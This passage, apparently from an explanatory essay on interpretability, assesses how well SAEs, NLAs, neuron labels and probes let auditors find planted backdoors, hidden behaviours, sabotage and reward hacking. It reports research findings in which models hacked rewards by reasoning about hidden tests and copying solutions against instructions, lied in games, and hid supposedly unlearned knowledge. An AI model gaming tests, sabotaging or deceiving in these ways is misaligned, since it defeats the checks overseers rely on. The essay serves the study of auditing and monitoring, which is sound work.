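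SAEs did not reliably help. They produced a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the habits. In an earlier version of this audit, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the invented documents and failed with one trained without them. An SAE can therefore lack a feature for something the model has learned because it rarely appeared in the SAE's training text.

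NLAs had limits in this audit. Explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned particular habits but not reward models. The NLAs also didn't help agents find significantly more of the habits. Agents that could search only the model's early training data did well without any interpretability tool, because a search for "reward model" led them almost straight to the invented documents. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the flawed model, so it inherited knowledge of the documents. This setup is realistic for a developer auditing its own model, but it means the verbalizer was not independent of the model it described.

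An audit also needs a comparison with an auditor who only talks to the model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes an agent that can send up to five prompts to both the altered model and the original but can't see inside either. Some of the models hide a secret word, and the study counts descriptions that contain that word separately from those that contain words like "hint" or "secret". A tool that produced only the second kind of description might have detected a theme of secrecy without identifying the word.

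In the second part of their work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron in an altered model with the same neuron in the original. The altered models have planted backdoors, bad behaviour that spread from narrow training, or preferences learned from apparently unrelated data. The neurons helped an auditor find these hidden behaviours. The altered models largely reused functions that neurons already had, so a label written for the original model may still apply after further training.

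Neurons also performed reasonably well on simpler tasks. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using each one's description, the passages that activated it most, and its contribution to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered behaviour about as well as trained methods.

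Shone and Dunlap then examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appear to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. An auditor who relied on the models' low test scores would have made the same mistake as one who takes an inactive feature to mean that the behaviour is absent.

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training can leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations. The flawed models' behavior is also often unsubtle. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company, but that model's sabotage was overt. Finding planted flaws is a reasonable minimum standard for a tool, and results from a tool that fails to find them should not carry much weight in a real investigation.

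### Whether models "know" that they are cheating

Natural misbehaviour is a tougher test when it leaves a record, as reward hacking often does. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports hacking in 50 to 96% of runs across three capable open models and three common tests of AI agents. The hacking included reasoning about hidden tests and copying solutions from memory against instructions. Goodfire's researchers computed a direction from simple artificial coding examples and built probes to detect hacking. The probes detected hacks that monitors reading the models' written reasoning had missed, and they worked on data well beyond their training examples.

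This is better evidence than a label based on web text because the researchers tested the signal against what the models did. The rate of false alarms on honest runs matters as much as the number of hacks caught, because an alarm that always goes off is 96% accurate if 96% of runs involve hacking.

The claim that models "know" goes further than the activation claim. Goodfire supports it partly with the internet text that most strongly activates the signal. One passage describes manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another describes a program that cheated by hiding information in an image. Both are about cheating, which supports the activation claim. But a model can represent cheating as a subject without representing its own action as cheating. The article puts "know" in quotation marks in the body but not in the title.

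*Breaking Bad* (2026) suggests another explanation for part of the signal. It notes that Goodfire's probes were trained on the hacking itself, and it studies a state that precedes hacking, in which the task is "going badly". The researchers built a direction for this state without any examples of hacking, and they report that steering with it causes hacking. A probe trained on hacking might partly detect this state. If so, it could still predict hacking well, but a high reading might mean only that the model was failing at its task.

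Two comparisons would help to separate these explanations. Researchers could give a model permission to use an answer key and see whether the signal falls even when the model takes the same action. They could also set an impossible task and check the signal in runs where the model honestly gives up. If it were high there too, "cheating" would be the wrong name for it. Until researchers make these comparisons, "the probe detects reward hacking" is a much safer statement than "the model knows that it is cheating".

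Statements of this sort are likely to become more important. In his December 2026 update on priorities at Anthropic, Lindsey says his team changed direction partly because written reasoning is becoming less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team now concentrates on monitoring misalignment that models don't express in words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey notes that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced a similar change at Google DeepMind, away from complete explanations and towards practical problems with measurable results.

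The shift to practical problems should help, because they often provide an outcome against which to test a label. But investigators will rely most on readings of a model's activations when its behaviour and writing reveal least, which is also when a wrong label is hardest to notice.

### Naming features so that mistakes stay visible

A good name makes it easy to see what people have and haven't tested. The safest basis is a neutral identifier that gives the model, layer, SAE and feature number. Descriptions and their exceptions can go next to it. A record for the coffin feature might read: "Layer 29. Fires on the letters 'coff', as in 'coffee' and 'coffin'. Original machine label: 'references to coffee'. Weakening it makes the model write 'casket' for 'coffin'. Comparison with neighbouring features: none."

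The record describes when a feature fires separately from what it does, because a label can cover one and miss the other. The automatic label for Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron, for example, described only when the neuron fires and missed the name. Dates in the record are also useful, because further training can change what a feature responds to.

Some machine concepts may have no English name. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in 2025 that people should coin new words for them, so that people and models could refer to the same thing without forcing it into an existing category. A new word would avoid the associations people already have with "deception" or "pain". However, readers took even the invented word "Depathapy" as a sign of a hidden cause, so a new word would not prevent reification and needs the same record of evidence as an old one.

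Careful naming in a technical paper can also disappear in the announcement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues devote a section of their paper to the false statements that NLAs produce, but the headline of Anthropic's article for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the method as turning "Claude's thoughts into text".

### Working through one "deception" feature

The feature labelled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" in Llama 3.3 70B is a good candidate for these checks because DeLeeuw and colleagues and Berg and colleagues have both steered what is very probably this same feature. The table adapts psychiatry's validators into checks on the feature. Two of Kendler's validators, earlier personality and demographic factors, have no close counterpart. The third column covers only the two steering studies.

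| Psychiatric validator | Check on the feature | Result for this feature | Use of the check elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical description | Judge a random sample of weak and strong firings | None reported | Done for the Golden Gate Bridge feature |
| Delimitation from other disorders | Try near-miss texts, rival labels and neighbouring features | None reported | Counterexamples tested for "reasoning" features; discrimination score only proposed |
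| Triggering events | Keep the lie the same and change what leads up to it | None reported | Similar test done for good and bad outcomes in a maze |
| Psychological tests | Compare the feature with a probe or an NLA | None reported | Done by Vicentino with a probe and by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues with an NLA |
| Family history | Look for the feature in SAEs trained from other seeds | None reported | Done for whole lists of features |
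| Stability over time | Measure the feature again after further training | None reported | Done for Hoffend's four features |
| Outcome at follow-up | Collect confirmed lies and count how often the feature is silent | The model lied, but nobody reported this feature's firing | Silence reported for other "deception" features, without rates |
| Response to treatment | Steer and remove the feature, and compare with random and neighbouring ones | Steering it either way did not stop the lies in one game; suppressing it with similar features made claims of consciousness more common | Random comparisons done for refusal and hallucination; neighbouring ones rare |

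Several of these checks have already caught mistakes. Counterexamples revealed features that responded to the wording of reasoning, the maze revealed a direction that depended on an announcement, and checking the answers showed that the supposed cure for hallucination did not work. Retraining with other seeds revealed unstable features. Other checks are mostly proposals, including the discrimination score, the full grid of neighbouring features and tasks, and a proper count of how often a feature stays inactive on confirmed lies.

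Some checks deserve more weight than others. Steering is one of the weaker ones because many different directions can have the same effect. Response to treatment was a similarly weak check in psychiatry. For this feature, a researcher could begin with the first two rows, which need only text and a judge. If the label passed both checks, the researcher could then measure the feature during the lies that DeLeeuw and colleagues have shown how to produce, and during honest answers in the same game.

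At present, an auditor who found this feature silent would have no measured miss rate with which to interpret the silence.
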